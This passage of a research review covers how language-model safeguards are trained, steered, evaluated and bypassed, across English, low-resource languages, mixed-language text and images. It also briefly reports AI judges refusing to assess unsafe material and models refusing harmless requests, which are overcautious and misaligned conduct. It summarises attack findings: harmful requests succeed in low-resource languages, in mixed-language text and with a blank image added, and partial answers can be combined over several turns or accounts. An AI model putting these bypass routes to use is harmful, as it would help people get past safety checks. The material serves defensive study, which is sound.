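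Yuan and colleagues first compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They then compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and an AI grader judged the answers.

The smaller pair of models is the fairer test of the method. Safe-completion training made answers to dual-use requests safer and slightly more helpful. Answers to harmless requests were about as safe as before and slightly more helpful. Answers to harmful requests were about as safe overall, though slightly less safe when the requests were about crime, and the helpfulness of the safe answers rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and an answer with concrete alternatives 3. GPT-5 was safer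 than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on harmful ones, but its other improvements may explain part of the difference.

People also compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts on crime-related topics, without seeing OpenAI's policy. The table gives the percentage of answers they considered safe and the percentage of comparisons in which they found each model's answer more helpful. The remaining comparisons were ties.

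| Comparison | Safe, refusal training | Safe, safe-completion training | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of a smaller model | 87 | 90 | 30 | 53 |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85 | 90 | 32 | 56 |

These results support OpenAI's claim that the extra help didn't make the models less safe overall, but OpenAI designed the method, wrote the policy and ran the tests.

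### How later models use it

OpenAI still trains and tests its models for safe completion, but the name of its main measure is misleading. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI defines the "safe completion rate" by whether a response or action breaks its policies, so a bare refusal counts as a success. The GPT-5.6 card used a more accurate name, "not_unsafe". OpenAI separately compares how helpful its models are on legitimate requests. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both safety and helpfulness, and was less likely to add judgmental warnings.

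The 2025 method focused less on the user's intent and more on the content of the answer. OpenAI has since given more weight to evidence about the user. Astra applies stricter limits on topics such as eating disorders and age-restricted goods when OpenAI believes a user is under 18. Some tests use conversations about self-harm or violence in which no single message reveals the danger. A separate safeguard can supply warning signs from the user's other conversations. When the model acts as an agent, the tests grade its actions as well as its final response.

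### Steering towards safe content

Developers can also change the form of an answer by steering, without further training. In *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering*, Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) introduced SafeSteer, a method with a separate vector for each category of harm. Each vector is a difference in means, pointing from unsafe text in that category towards safe text. The safe text can be a general collection, so developers don't need a harmless counterpart for every harmful example. One intended use is a character in a crime-themed game, who has to discuss crime without refusing but should still avoid certain subjects.

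In one example, a user asks for ways to insult someone who is pale. The unsteered model lists variations on "white as a sheet". The steered model suggests telling a pale friend to get some sunlight, or asking "Are you okay?" in case they feel ill.

On the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, steering cut unsafe answers from 85 to 3 percent for prompts about terrorism and organised crime, and from 61 to 3 percent for hate speech. On the older Llama 2, the rates fell only from 83 to 48 percent and from 57 to 32 percent. But Llama 3's steered answers weren't very useful. On a scale that typically runs from 0 to 4, its helpfulness score rose from 0.51 to 0.60 for terrorism and organised crime and fell from 0.52 to 0.44 for hate speech, and its answers became less coherent in both categories. The chat version of Llama 2 gave more helpful steered answers, which scored above 3. Ghosh and colleagues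 conclude that SafeSteer isn't reliable enough to be a service's only safeguard.

### From refusal to alternatives

A model that already refuses most harmful requests may still do so unhelpfully. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) try to keep the refusal and add an explanation or a safe alternative. Their method uses two directions in the model's activations. The refusal direction, as in AdaSteer, comes from comparing harmful prompts the model refused with ones it answered. The team found the alternative direction by having the model refuse the same requests in two styles, one with a reason and a safe suggestion and one with neither, and taking the difference between the average activations. They then removed the part of the alternative direction that overlapped with the refusal direction.

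The gate measures how well the prompt's last activation $h^\ell$ lines up with the refusal direction $v^\ell$ at each of the model's *L* layers, and takes the average:

$$g = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\cos(h^\ell, v^\ell)$$

The program steers only if *g* is above zero. This gate detects whether the model is already inclined to refuse, so it can miss a harmful request that the model is about to answer. It opened for 77 percent of harmful prompts on Llama 3.1 and 81 percent on Qwen2.5, and at least 96 percent of the prompts that opened it were harmful.

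Once the gate opens, the strengths of the two directions change with each token *i*, up to a maximum length *T* of 512:

$$\lambda_{\text{refuse}} = a\left(1-\sqrt{i/T}\right), \qquad \lambda_{\text{alternative}} = b\left(1+\sqrt{i/T}\right)$$

For Llama 3.1, *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 1. The first strength falls from 1.5 at the start to 0.75 at token 128 and 0 at token 512, while the second rises from 1 to 1.5 and then 2 at the same points. An answer might begin "I can't provide that" and continue "However, I can provide information on...".

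With the gate switched off, changing the two strengths gradually produced both a refusal and an alternative in 80 percent of answers to one set of harmful requests. That share fell to 72 percent when the order was reversed, 53 percent when both strengths were held constant, and 12 percent when the switch came abruptly after the first sentence.

An alternative isn't necessarily safe. Kwon and colleagues therefore measure the leakage rate, which is the share of answers offering an alternative that also contain harmful information. The share of all answers that offer a safe alternative is then

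$$\text{safe alternatives} = \text{alternatives} \times (1 - \text{leakage rate})$$

If 80 percent of answers offer an alternative and 5 percent of those leak, the result is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76 percent. The table gives average percentages over four sets of plainly worded harmful requests. SafeSwitch uses a probe to decide when to steer towards refusal.

| Model | Steering | Alternatives | Leakage rate | Safe alternatives |
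|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | None | 24.5 | 8.6 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | AdaSteer | 39.4 | 10.7 | 35.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | SafeSteer | 32.0 | 3.0 | 31.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | ALTSTEER | 74.6 | 18.0 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | None | 89.8 | 6.1 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | SafeSwitch | 94.0 | 3.7 | 90.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | ALTSTEER | 90.3 | 8.0 | 83.1 |

ALTSTEER nearly tripled how often Llama 3.1 offered a safe alternative but didn't help on Qwen2.5, which already offered one most of the time. Mathematics scores stayed almost unchanged on both models, and Llama still answered 93.6 percent of XSTest's harmless questions. On Mistral 7B, which has weaker safety training, ALTSTEER raised the share of answers with both a refusal and an alternative from 38 to 49 percent on one test set but only from 42 to 43 percent on another.

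A simpler method was at least as good as ALTSTEER at producing such answers. It detects a bare refusal and has the model rewrite it with one safe suggestion. On Llama 3.1, 90 percent of its answers to AdvBench requests contained both a refusal and an alternative, compared with 79 percent for ALTSTEER. Rewriting took an average of 1.6 model runs per request instead of one, but it needs no access to activations, so a business could use it with a closed model. The comparison does not include the leakage rate for the rewritten answers.

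### Risks that the user didn't intend

Some requests are dangerous because of the situation, even if the user means no harm. Someone who is driving might ask an assistant to help answer a friend's text message, and a helpful reply could cause an accident. A filter that looks for harmful intent would miss the danger. *AURA* (Adak, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) addresses such cases by checking each step of an answer against the situation.

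The model first writes two answers, criticises them and produces a revised one. With all of this in its prompt, it writes up to eight new answers in numbered steps. A second model, with seven billion parameters, gives each step *j* a score $c_j$ for logical coherence and a score $a_j$ for safety in the circumstances. The program picks the answer with the highest average over its *t* steps:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t}(c_j + a_j)$$

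To train the scoring model, the team used about 15,000 sequences of steps that GPT-4o had labelled.

In the main test, an AI judge decided whether each answer was at least as safe as two reference answers. Choosing among eight answers raised the share that met this standard from 28 to 71 percent on Qwen2.5, from 11 to 69 percent on Llama 3.1 and from 11 to 41 percent on Gemma 2. Without the self-criticism, the shares were 34, 15 and 14 percent, so scoring the steps seems to help little by itself. People who compared 100 pairs of answers judged AURA's answer safer in 81 percent of them. Neither comparison measured whether the safer answer was also useful.

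The scoring model was wrong in over 28 percent of the sampled cases involving physical harm, compared with under 12 percent for ordinary goals. For example, it missed the danger in a step about hiking on exposed ridges in a thunderstorm. Averaging can also hide a dangerous step. If every score is 0 or 1, a seven-step answer with one unsafe step and no other fault averages 1.86. A safe answer with two illogical steps averages 1.71, so the program would choose the unsafe one.

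### Does partial help leak harmful information?

Safe completion may reveal too much where a refusal would reveal nothing, but a model trained to refuse often answers dual-use requests in full, as o3 did with one of the questions about fireworks. In the test on the smaller pair of models, safe-completion training made answers to such requests safer. Answers that were still unsafe also tended to be less harmful. When Yuan and colleagues tested 620 prompts related to biological risks, an AI grader rated 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. The smaller pair shifted in the same direction.

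The objection is stronger when the request is plainly harmful and the model would otherwise have refused. Some alternatives leak harmful information, and on Llama 3.1, ALTSTEER raised the share of all answers containing such an alternative from about 2 to 13 percent. Nearly all its alternatives accompanied a refusal, so at least 11 percent of answers refused the request and still leaked harmful information. The test for leakage was broad, counting any detail that could help, but it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 98 percent of 200 answers. The measure of safe alternatives can hide this problem because it rises whenever the safe suggestions outnumber the new leaks.

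Starting with a refusal reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Kwon and colleagues found a leakage rate of 18 percent with the refusal first and 25 percent with the alternative direction alone. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* describes a way to find the part of a steering vector that weakens safety and remove it while keeping the vector's intended effect. This might help more than ALTSTEER's simpler step of removing the overlap with refusal.

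Someone could also ask a series of questions and combine the partial answers. Yuan and colleagues graded each answer separately, so their results don't measure this risk. OpenAI's later tests come closer to measuring it, because attackers question the model over several turns and adapt to what it writes. Astra resisted these attackers better than earlier models, but an attacker could also divide the questions among several accounts or models from different companies.

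## Why do safeguards weaken in other languages, and what repairs them?

Most of the evidence so far comes from requests in English. The same models refuse harmful requests much less reliably in low-resource languages, which have little text in the training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) measured refusals in 23 languages on three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. On average, the models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9 percent in low-resource ones.

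### The size of the gap

The team sorted languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Ten languages with more than 1 percent, including English, Chinese and Japanese, counted as high-resource, and seven with 0.1 to 1 percent, such as Arabic and Hindi, as medium-resource. The low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The team gave the models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each language, nearly all machine-translated from English, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge which responses were refusals. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

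| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, high-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 1.7 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 0.6 | 5.9 |

Aziz and colleagues summarise both kinds of error as refusal selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. The three models averaged about 87 in high-resource languages and 34 in low-resource ones. In Amharic, Qwen2.5 refused 4.4 percent of harmful requests and 5.4 percent of harmless ones, so its refusals were essentially unrelated to harm.

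The amount of web text in a language is only a rough guide to how well a model's safeguards work in that language. Gemma 2 refused 86 percent of harmful requests in Swahili, while Llama 3.1 refused 57 percent in Japanese, which has far more text on the web.

### Does the model miss the harm or fail to act on it?

A model might answer a harmful request in Khmer because its activations hardly differ from those for a harmless request. Or the activations might differ clearly, but in a way that doesn't trigger a refusal. In the first case the model probably needs more training in Khmer, while in the second a small adjustment might be enough.

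In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that poor separation of harmful and harmless requests is a key cause of weaker safeguards in other languages. They translated English requests into 13 other languages to build PolyRefuse, the dataset that Aziz and colleagues later extended. They found that refusal directions are nearly parallel across languages, so a direction computed from German or Thai prompts also controls refusal in other languages. When they added the English direction to Gemma 2's activations, the model stopped complying with harmful requests in most languages, and its compliance in Yoruba fell from 58 to 28 percent.

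If languages share a refusal direction, something else must explain the failures. In English, harmful and harmless prompts form distinct clusters of activations. In other languages the clusters are closer together, and the harmful prompts that the models answered lie between them. To measure this, Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score. If *a* is a prompt's average distance from prompts of its own kind, and *b* its average distance from prompts of the other kind, its score is

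$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score is close to 1 for tight clusters that are far apart, and close to 0 for clusters that overlap. For Llama 3.1 the average was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.23 in Chinese. Yoruba had a higher average than German, at 0.32, yet Llama complied with 83 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5 percent in German. Separation by this measure therefore doesn't predict in which languages the safeguards will fail.

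Aziz and colleagues tested the alternative by computing one harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and scoring each request by how far its activation lay along that direction. The AUC, which is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, was above 0.85 for most languages (guessing would give 0.5), including some in which the model rarely refused. Removing the direction at a middle layer also changed behaviour, cutting refusals in high-resource languages to nearly zero on Qwen2.5 and to under 15 percent on the other two models.

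Scores were lower overall in low-resource languages. Suppose that harmful requests in English score about 8, harmless ones score about 2, and the model refuses anything above 5. In Khmer, harmful requests might score 4 and harmless ones −1. Every harmful request still scores higher than every harmless one, but all of them fall below 5, so the model answers them. As this account predicts, adding the direction to the activations restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed more of it than high-resource ones.

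The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the silhouette score uses every number in the activation, while the AUC uses only the activation's position along one line. Suppose that harmful prompts lie at (1, 10) and (1, −10), and harmless ones at (0, 10) and (0, −10). The first number separates the two groups perfectly, so the AUC along it is 1. But the large differences in the second number, which might reflect the topic, lower the silhouette score to −0.47. Wang and colleagues also note that they measured activations at the point where refusal starts, and that a model may detect harm earlier.

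The signal may be much weaker in languages with even less text. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended PolyRefuse to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 complied with 5 percent of harmful requests in English, 25 percent in Belarusian, 88 percent in Bashkir and 92 percent in Tajik. Silhouette scores fell from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian and about 0.05 in the other two. Adding the English refusal direction nearly eliminated compliance in Belarusian but only about halved it in Bashkir and Tajik. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts had no reliable effect in any language tested. Poor recognition of harm therefore remains a plausible cause in the languages with the least text, even if it can't explain most of the failures in Swahili or Khmer.

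### Recalibrating with a few examples

Researchers have measured this problem much more often than they have tried to fix it. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies published between 2021 and 2025, and only 11 proposed a repair.

If harmful requests in a language score too low, a few examples may show how far the scores have shifted. Aziz and colleagues built what they call a few-shot latent gate on this idea. They computed a harmfulness direction for each high-resource language and found the ten dimensions that best summarise these directions. A small classifier *g* reads an activation's position in those dimensions. It learns from high-resource examples plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language, which also help set its threshold τ. The program then changes the activation *h* in one of two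 ways:

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \lambda v & \text{if } g(h) > \tau \\ h - (v^{\top}h)\,v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *v* is the shared harmfulness direction, scaled to length 1. The gate pushes apparently harmful requests towards refusal and removes the harmfulness signal from the rest. The strength λ is the 75th-percentile score for harmful requests in high-resource languages minus the 25th-percentile score for harmless ones. If those scores were 9 and 1, λ would be 8, and the Khmer request that scored 4 would move to 12, well above the level at which the model refuses.

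The table compares the average selectivity of the gate, CAST and AdaSteer in the six low-resource languages. CAST steers the model only on requests that look harmful, and AdaSteer adapts how strongly it steers to each request. In the last column, CAST and AdaSteer had the same training examples as the gate.

| Model | No steering | CAST | AdaSteer | Gate, no target-language examples | Gate, 32 examples of each kind |
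|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 15.3 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 60.1 | 63.0 | 7.8 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 26.6 | 22.5 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 33.6 | 6.8 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

CAST scored 33.6, no better than the unmodified models. AdaSteer's 6.8 probably understates its performance, because it averaged about 29 with its developers' own training data. Even that is worse than no steering. Llama needed the target-language examples because the gate made it less selective without them.

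With the examples, average refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9 to 67.2 percent, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.9 to 12.7 percent. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test hardly changed, and answers took at most about 2 percent longer. But the models still failed to refuse about a third of harmful requests. On Gemma, the gate had classified the request as harmless in 94 percent of these failures. On Qwen, the gate had classified the request correctly in 68 percent of them, but steering did not produce a refusal. In Amharic, the gate flagged 84 percent of harmful requests on Qwen, yet more than half of all harmful requests were steered but still not refused. The phrase "action failures" in the paper's title therefore describes Qwen's remaining failures much better than Gemma's.

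### Editing the attention heads that a language uses

A developer who would rather not run extra code with every request can edit the model's weights instead. In *Soteria*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) edit only attention heads that matter for processing a particular language. To find them, they translated simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite, into each language. They gave the model examples with shuffled answers, which makes it less likely to answer the next question correctly, then replaced one head's output with its usual output on correct examples. They measured the head's effect as the change in the probability of the right answer, so a rise from 10 to 25 percent would be an effect of 15 percentage points. They treated the heads with the largest average effects as important.

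The edit itself subtracts a harm vector from the model's weights, as in *Safety Arithmetic*. The team set this vector to zero everywhere except in the weights that carry the important heads' outputs to the rest of the model. If θ is the model's weights, $\hat H$ the trimmed harm vector and λ the strength, the edited model is

$$\hat\theta = \theta - \lambda \hat H$$

In a model with eight billion parameters and 1,024 heads, editing half the heads changes 512 × 128 × 4,096 weights, or about 3 percent of the total.

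A second version of the method makes a single edit for all languages, using heads that are important in at least three quarters of them. The table shows its effect on attack success rates, in percent, for harmful requests from the MultiJail dataset.

| Language | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | Mistral | Phi 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43 → 26 | 35 → 25 | 35 → 12 | 21 → 4 |
| Chinese | 51 → 20 | 23 → 10 | 37 → 8 | 22 → 4 |
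| Spanish | 37 → 20 | 13 → 11 | 20 → 19 | 18 → 10 |
| French | 41 → 10 | 20 → 4 | 27 → 19 | 25 → 0 |
| German | 36 → 19 | 23 → 6 | 29 → 22 | 16 → 4 |
| Hindi | 54 → 22 | 37 → 20 | 27 → 18 | 35 → 20 |
| Arabic | 32 → 23 | 8 → 8 | 32 → 28 | 21 → 18 |
| Thai | 49 → 34 | 26 → 8 | 33 → 28 | 21 → 20 |
| Bulgarian | 39 → 20 | 15 → 10 | 25 → 17 | 19 → 14 |
| Bengali | 34 → 32 | 14 → 11 | 20 → 2 | 16 → 15 |
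| Tamil | 52 → 22 | 47 → 34 | 10 → 4 | 26 → 22 |
| Telugu | 30 → 16 | 30 → 28 | 5 → 2 | 23 → 21 |

The edit helped in nearly every case, but often helped least in languages where models have the least safety training. On Phi 3.5, the average rate fell from 20 to 4 percent in the five high-resource languages, but only from 22 to 19 percent in Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. On XThreatBench, the team's own test, the edit made Phi 3.5 worse in five of the twelve languages, and the rate in Thai rose from 5 to 16 percent. The edit barely affected general ability, and Llama's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 73 to 72.9 with the language-specific version.

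The results may be uneven partly because the method picks heads by their role in ordinary tasks. The heads that help a model name capitals in Bengali may not be the ones that contribute to its harmful answers in Bengali. The starting rates also come from the same broad question about ethical concerns that SafeInfer put to GPT-4o, so they may include some answers that gave no real help with anything harmful.

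### Training for the same behaviour in every language

Another approach is to train the model to treat a request the same way in every language. Aziz and colleagues cite two methods from 2026, *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* and *LASA*, that aim for consistent internal representations across languages. The idea resembles consistency training against jailbreaks, but with translated requests instead of disguised ones. If training moved the activations for Khmer requests to where the English ones are, the model's existing tendency to refuse would apply to them without a gate. Consistency only helps if the behaviour being copied is good, because a model that answers a harmful request in both languages is also consistent.

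Developers can also train directly on examples in the languages concerned. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) did this in ten African languages, using harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. Training raised the F1 score of Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, from 75.5 to 86.8 for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in those languages. The model also gave more proper refusals and less broken text. Adding explicit safety labels to the examples left the F1 score about the same, but improved Tiny Aya Earth's answers and made a second model's answers worse. Krasnodębska and colleagues also found that small models fine-tuned for one language are often safer in it than larger multilingual ones. But this approach needs good data in every language, which low-resource languages lack.

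### Translating the request first

A service could avoid much of this work by translating each request into English and applying its English safeguards. The closest evidence comes from Azime and colleagues, who tested models on matching prompts in English and in African languages. They wrote the prompts in English first, so the English scores are roughly what this approach would get with perfect translation. The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings, out of 100, of how safely some of the models responded.

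| Model | African languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 |

Translation could help the weaker models a great deal, but GPT-5.6 Luna would gain almost nothing. The real benefit would be smaller than the table suggests, because translators make mistakes. Banerjee and colleagues warn that translating a request before filtering it can distort how the filter classifies it. Someone who writes in Swahili also expects an answer in Swahili, so the service would have to translate both the request and the answer. If it translated only for the filter, the main model would still answer the original request with its weaker Swahili safeguards.

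### Guards trained on many languages

A multilingual guard processes the original text without translating it first. Some general guards already do well outside English, as Qwen3Guard did on Russian prompts, but Russian is a high-resource language.

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained guards on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About three quarters were machine translations of WildGuard's training data, and the rest were real conversations. On PolyGuard's own test set, the seven-billion-parameter version scored an F1 of 87 for detecting harmful prompts, against 68 for Llama Guard 3. On MultiJail it scored 94 in English and 86 in other languages. The 17 languages include Hindi, Thai and Czech, but none of the six in which Aziz and colleagues found the largest gap.

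*MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) used far less data, with 30,000 examples in English and 6,000 in Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. Its eight-billion-parameter guard writes out its reasoning before giving a label. After ordinary fine-tuning, the team trained the guard with rewards for correct labels and introduced harder examples in stages. GPT-4o-mini made these examples by rewriting prompts with local slang, places and foods. A prompt counted as harder if its meaning was further from the original after machine translation back into English.

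The table gives F1 scores on two multilingual test sets. "Seen" means MrGuard's five training languages, and "unseen" means three others, such as French, Hindi and Swahili.

| Guard | RTP-LX, seen | RTP-LX, unseen | XSafety, seen | XSafety, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 91.0 | 86.9 | 94.6 | 92.1 |
| GuardReasoner | 78.5 | 61.4 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
| WildGuard | 65.4 | 34.3 | 74.4 | 60.6 |
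| Llama Guard 3 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 61.9 | 60.9 |

MrGuard lost only two to four points on languages outside its training data. GuardReasoner, which also reasons but was trained only on English, came second, so reasoning may help a guard generalise across languages. These scores can't be compared with those in the PolyGuard paper. On XSafety in languages other than English, Llama Guard 3 scored about 61 in the MrGuard paper and 26 in the PolyGuard paper, which added its own harm labels to the dataset.

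Neither guard was trained on African languages. When Azime and colleagues tested existing guards in ten of them, nearly half scored an F1 of 53 or less at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly erred by missing harmful prompts, while the others mostly erred by flagging harmless ones. General-purpose models did better, and one with nine billion parameters and extra training in African languages scored 90.6. The team then trained a 270-million-parameter guard on African-language data, and it performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. For a business with little computing power, a small guard trained on the languages its customers use may be a better choice than a large general one.

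### Messages that mix languages

Code-mixing means using two or more languages in one message, as many bilingual people do. It causes trouble for a service that translates messages first, because translation programs usually have to identify a single source language. A guard trained on each language only separately may also misjudge mixed messages.

Yang and colleagues tested six guards on MultiJail requests that GPT-4 had turned into mixtures of several languages. The table gives each guard's F1 score on the English originals and its average F1 score across the mixed versions.

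| Guard | English | Mixed languages | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 98.2 | 96.7 | 1.5 |
| GuardReasoner | 95.4 | 93.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.7 | 77.1 | 3.6 |
| WildGuard | 95.2 | 81.8 | 13.3 |
| DuoGuard | 90.6 | 71.2 | 19.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.7 | 45.6 | 41.1 |

F1 understates the damage here. MultiJail contains only harmful requests, so a guard can't lose points for false alarms. If precision is therefore 100 percent, WildGuard caught about 91 percent of the English requests and 69 percent of the mixed ones, while Aegis 2.0 caught about 77 and 30 percent. The test also can't measure whether MrGuard flags harmless mixed messages.

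The mixtures are artificial, since someone who switches between Hindi and English in a chat normally uses just those two languages and may write the Hindi in Latin letters. Kumar and colleagues report that training on real conversations made PolyGuard more robust to mixed-language text, so it could help with such messages.

### What translated tests and automatic judges distort

Most multilingual tests start from English. Krasnodębska and colleagues warn that machine translation introduces grammatical errors and shifts in meaning, especially in low-resource languages. If a translation turns a harmful request into a harmless or meaningless one, the test wrongly counts answering it as a safety failure.

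Aziz and colleagues checked whether their requests had lost meaning in translation by translating them back into English and comparing them with the originals. The harmful requests had an average similarity score of 93 out of 100 for Japanese and 92 for Amharic. Qwen2.5 refused 81 percent of them in Japanese and 4 percent in Amharic, so loss of meaning probably doesn't explain much of the gap. But the check can't show whether a translated sentence sounds natural or whether an Amharic speaker would write it.

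Automatic judges are a bigger concern. Wang and colleagues and Aziz and colleagues both tested Qwen2.5-7B on 572 harmful PolyRefuse prompts in each language. Wang and colleagues translated the answers into English and had WildGuard label them, while Aziz and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label the answers. The two studies found similar refusal rates in English (90.4 and 89.5 percent) but not in Yoruba (26 and 43.5 percent). Wang and colleagues didn't always find the lower rate. For Llama 3.1 in Japanese, they found 75 percent and Aziz and colleagues found 57 percent. Other differences between the studies may contribute to these gaps, but a judging error this large could hide much of a repair's benefit or create much of its apparent benefit.

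People who checked 600 of GPT-4o-mini's labels in low-resource languages agreed with 92.5 percent of them. But they judged that 32 of the 146 answers it had labeled as refusals were not refusals. The true refusal rate in these languages is therefore probably below the reported 43.9 percent, which would make the gap wider than reported.

Safety is especially hard to judge when a model writes a language poorly, because the model can look safer than it is. Azime and colleagues found many cases of "incidental non-assistance", in which a model failed to help with a harmful request only because its answer was garbled or incomplete. In African languages, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B scored 47 out of 100 for safety and 6 for the quality of its language. If a later version writes better Wolof but has no better safety training, its answers could become useful to someone planning harm. Incidental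 non-assistance may also partly explain Mistral's starting attack success rate of only 5 percent in Telugu.

Models used as judges can also refuse to assess unsafe material. Some of the candidates that Azime and colleagues considered blocked it. Banerjee and colleagues left out answers that GPT-4o declined to label, which may have removed some of the most harmful ones. The judge in the African-language tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, may also have favoured the top-rated model, GPT-5.6 Luna, because both come from the same family.

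### Harm that depends on culture

Even a perfect translation of an English test would leave out harms that its writers never thought of. A message that stirs up a local ethnic dispute may contain no violent words and seem harmless to an outsider. Banerjee and colleagues, citing their own NAACL 2025 paper on cultural sensitivity, say that models with seven or eight billion parameters are at greater risk of giving culturally insensitive answers.

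AfriGuard is an attempt to test for such harms. Azime and colleagues drew up ten categories of harm from existing tests, company policies and meetings with two experts on AI governance in Africa. For each country, Grok 3 wrote about 250 scenarios, and local annotators checked whether they were plausible and true to the culture. Each scenario yielded two harmless and two harmful prompts, so a guard couldn't score well just by flagging sensitive topics. Three native speakers labelled every prompt, and reviewers corrected the translations.

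Many models could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but none reached an F1 of 60 at naming the type of harm. Systemic and ethical risks were among the hardest categories. The AI judge also rated how well answers reflected local culture. For the same scenarios, Llama 3.1 8B scored 33 out of 100 in African languages and 78 in English, while Gemma 4 31B scored 72 and 83. Part of the apparent cultural ignorance is therefore a problem with language. The English scores still leave room for improvement, and the AI judge may miss local meanings.

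IndoSafety tests models in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. Its harmful prompts include some that native speakers wrote about religious, ethnic and regional tensions. On the full set, the three models that Aziz and colleagues studied refused only 6 to 16 percent of harmful prompts. The gate raised this to 60 to 89 percent and missed only about 3 percent of the prompts about regional sensitivities, which suggests that a general signal of harm also covers some local cases. But IndoSafety has no matching harmless prompts, so it can't show whether the gate would also block a student's question about the history of a separatist movement.

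### Who should set the norms?

Large companies and industry groups set most of the norms. Soteria's test follows Meta's content rules, PolyGuard uses categories from the industry group MLCommons, and MrGuard's labels come from an Nvidia dataset. These rules will miss some local harms and may block speech that is normal elsewhere. Krasnodębska and colleagues note that people from different cultures disagree about what is harmful, particularly in politics and religion.

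Local annotators are better placed to judge local harm, but they still disagree. When Kumar and colleagues had people label prompts and answers as safe or harmful, their average agreement was only 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A majority vote among three people produces a single label, but it can erase a minority's view in the disputes where that view matters most. Local definitions of harm can also serve a government's interests. IndoSafety's categories include regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, Indonesia's state ideology. A rule against inciting violence over these subjects protects people, but a broad rule against discussing them would mainly protect the state.

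Help with weapons or child abuse is harmful everywhere, so developers can apply one rule in all languages and concentrate on making it work equally well in each. But for insults, religion and politics, people from the affected communities, including minorities, should help write the rules, and developers should publish them so that others can object. Separate rules for each country are technically feasible with guards that accept a written policy, provided the guards understand the language well enough to apply them.

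## How are models guarded against harm in images, audio and video?

Many models now accept images, recordings and video as well as text. Adding even a harmless image, recording or video to a request can weaken a model's refusals, much as changing the language can. The seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model (a language model that also takes images), gave unsafe answers to 2 percent of one set of harmful written requests. When a blank image was added to each request, it gave unsafe answers to 57 percent.

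### How an image reaches the language model

Most vision-language models join two networks that developers first trained separately. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors. A connector, often only a layer or two of weights, then converts these into the kind of vector that the language model uses for tokens. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardAlign*, write the result as

$$Z = [\,G(\Phi(x)),\ z_1, \dots, z_L\,]$$

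where *x* is the image, Φ the encoder, *G* the connector, and $z_1$ to $z_L$ the vectors for the words of the prompt. The language model treats the whole list as one sequence. Since the image comes first, every word can draw on it.

Each text token's vector comes from a fixed table, but the connector can produce vectors that match no token. Zhu and colleagues, following earlier work, argue that this difference lets harmful images past safeguards built for text.

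### What an image does to refusals

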